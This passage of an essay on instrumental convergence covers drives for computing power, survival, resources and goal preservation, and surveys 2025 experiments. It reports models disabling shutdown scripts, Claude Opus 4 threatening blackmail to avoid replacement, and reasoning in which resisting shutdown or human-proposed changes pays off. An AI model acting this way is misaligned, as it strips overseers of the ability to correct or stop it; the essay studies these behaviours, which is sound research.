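An agent with unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, has no use for a faster computer. Only an agent that might miss a better option has reason to seek more computing power or better algorithms. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists both under Omohundro's drive for creativity. The results that rule out a perfect optimizer therefore help support the claim that advanced AI would have this drive.

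The strength of the drive to acquire computing power depends on how much further search would gain. If the values of options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of k randomly chosen options is worth k/(k + 1) on average. Inspecting a second option adds about 0.17, but inspecting an eleventh adds less than 0.01. A machine with this problem soon has enough computing power, and buying more could easily make it worse off if the purchase delayed its work.

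In an open-ended search, such as one for a new drug, it can be worthwhile to keep looking for much longer. If the options are combinations of many decisions, a better algorithm may help more than better hardware. But a machine that changes how it thinks may not be able to predict its later choices, and Gallow suggests this could make some agents less likely to improve themselves.

### Survival and resources

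A machine needs little foresight to adopt survival as an instrumental goal. It only has to predict that it will finish fewer tasks if it is off, and even a machine that plans each task separately (an example of choice bracketing) can make this prediction for a single task. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments of this kind need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The obvious candidate is raising the probability of achieving it, and a machine can estimate that probability without being coherent in all its other choices.

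Suppose a machine gets 10 points for finishing a job and 4 for stopping now. If it tries to prevent a shutdown and fails, its operators discard the work and it gets 0. Resisting has the higher expected score if it succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time. This comparison is simple, but the probability of success may be hard to estimate.

Designers can also change a machine's incentive to avoid shutdown. If the machine gets 10 points for stopping when asked, it has no reason to resist. If its job ends in an hour, the job gives it no reason to survive longer than that.

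Seeking resources takes a little more foresight, because the machine must see a use for them and compare it with what it must give up to get them. Learning can replace some of this foresight. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent like this seeks a resource without calculating what the resource is for, so limits on its planning would not prevent the behaviour. Thorstad considers such cases weak evidence about advanced AI because they involve very simple systems, and expects broad training to make similar errors rarer. That seems likely for errors as crude as this one, but a learned tendency to seek money or influence would be harder to notice, since both are useful in many situations.

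### Preserving goals

Gallow's analysis supports goal preservation more strongly than any other goal on the usual list. Suppose a machine will choose between prizes a and b, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it cares only about the prizes, changing its desires never helps and sometimes makes it miss the prize it now prefers. If it also cares whether its desires change, there are three possible results: a with the old desires, b with the old desires, and a with the new ones. If the values it assigns to these results are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

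*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right about irrationality, but it matters less for predicting a machine that scores each action by its effect on its current goal. Such a machine would score abandoning the goal like any other action, and the score would usually be low.

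Computability limits cause more trouble when a machine tries to improve itself while keeping its goal, because it must check that its successor will pursue the same goal. If that depends on how the successor would behave on every possible input, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can check it correctly for every program.

The machine does not need to judge every program, because it can choose which successors to consider. Several methods can work in particular cases:

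- It can replace a single component, such as the routine that multiplies numbers, after proving that the new one always gives the same results.
- It can let the successor suggest plans but keep its old program for scoring them. This fails if the plans become too complicated for the old program to assess.
- It can consider only successors with a fixed time limit and a small number of possible inputs, and test them all.
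- It can accept a successor only if someone supplies a proof that it is safe, and then check the proof.

Proof has a further limit, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove, from certain axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but will face situations that the machine cannot foresee. The natural argument for approving the successor is:

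1. The successor will take an action only if the axioms prove that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the axioms prove is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The machine cannot prove step 2 in general. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it already proves. The machine could therefore vouch in advance only for conclusions it can prove without the successor's help, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. It can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but the successor after that would need still weaker ones.

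This obstacle prevents a machine from giving its successor blanket approval, but the machine can still evaluate individual actions. If the successor proves that an action is safe, the original machine can check the proof and reach the same conclusion from its own axioms. It can also accept a high probability of safety instead of a proof, as people do when they hire someone or install software. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that logical inductors learn to trust their own future probabilities, which suggests that the difficulty is less severe for agents that do not require proof.

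Rice's theorem and the Löbian obstacle are a greater problem for safe self-improvement than for goal preservation, because a machine can keep its goal by leaving its program unchanged. A cautious machine might therefore improve itself slowly. It might also resist changes that humans propose, since it has no general way to verify those either. A machine that puts less weight on preserving its goals might accept some risk that its successor will have different ones in exchange for a large gain in ability. Omohundro's drives can conflict, and these theorems don't determine which drive would prevail.

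### What trained systems do

In 2025 several experiments tested AI models for behaviour like this. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish. In an early round of tests, OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs without any instruction about shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with an instruction to allow it.

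Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a different explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, so they may have been unsure which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing shutdown mattered more, o3 stopped resisting. The Palisade team later found that some other models still interfered after clearer instructions, so ambiguity probably explains much of the behaviour but not all of it.

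The Palisade researchers also suggested that training on mathematics and programming may reward models for getting around obstacles. If so, a model could disable a shutdown script out of habit, without working out that it needs to stay on. Researchers could separate habit from instrumental reasoning by testing whether a model still resists shutdown when staying on would not help with its task. In either case, the behaviour took only a few steps, which fits the view that resisting shutdown needs little foresight.

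Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one fictional scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so this figure does not indicate how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The models may also have been continuing a story whose ending seemed obvious. But in a version where Claude had to state whether it believed the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive far more often when it said yes than when it said the situation was a test. Play-acting alone does not easily explain that difference.

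Thorstad reports a more reassuring result: when asked to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows the model understood what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do, because some models in Anthropic's experiment also acknowledged that blackmail was wrong and then blackmailed someone anyway.

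*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with early attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human intentions into the apes' behavior. It calls for proper control conditions and clearer theories. The warning about anecdotes also applies to people who cite a model's polite refusal in a chat as evidence against scheming.

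In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the standard assumption that an AI system must be fixated on one narrow goal and pursue it by cold calculation. He says that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these. He still takes the danger seriously, partly because a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction or carry a moral idea to an extreme.

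If Amodei is right, the inference from "useful for most goals" to "pursued at any cost" is weaker, because a machine with many motives will often have some that count against seizing power, just as Thorstad has motives that count against robbing a bank. The argument that the machine would try to survive is less affected, since being switched off would frustrate nearly all of its motives. A model that sought power because it was imitating a character would not need to be a maximizer, or even to have a good reason for wanting power, so no limit on optimization would rule out this kind of power-seeking.
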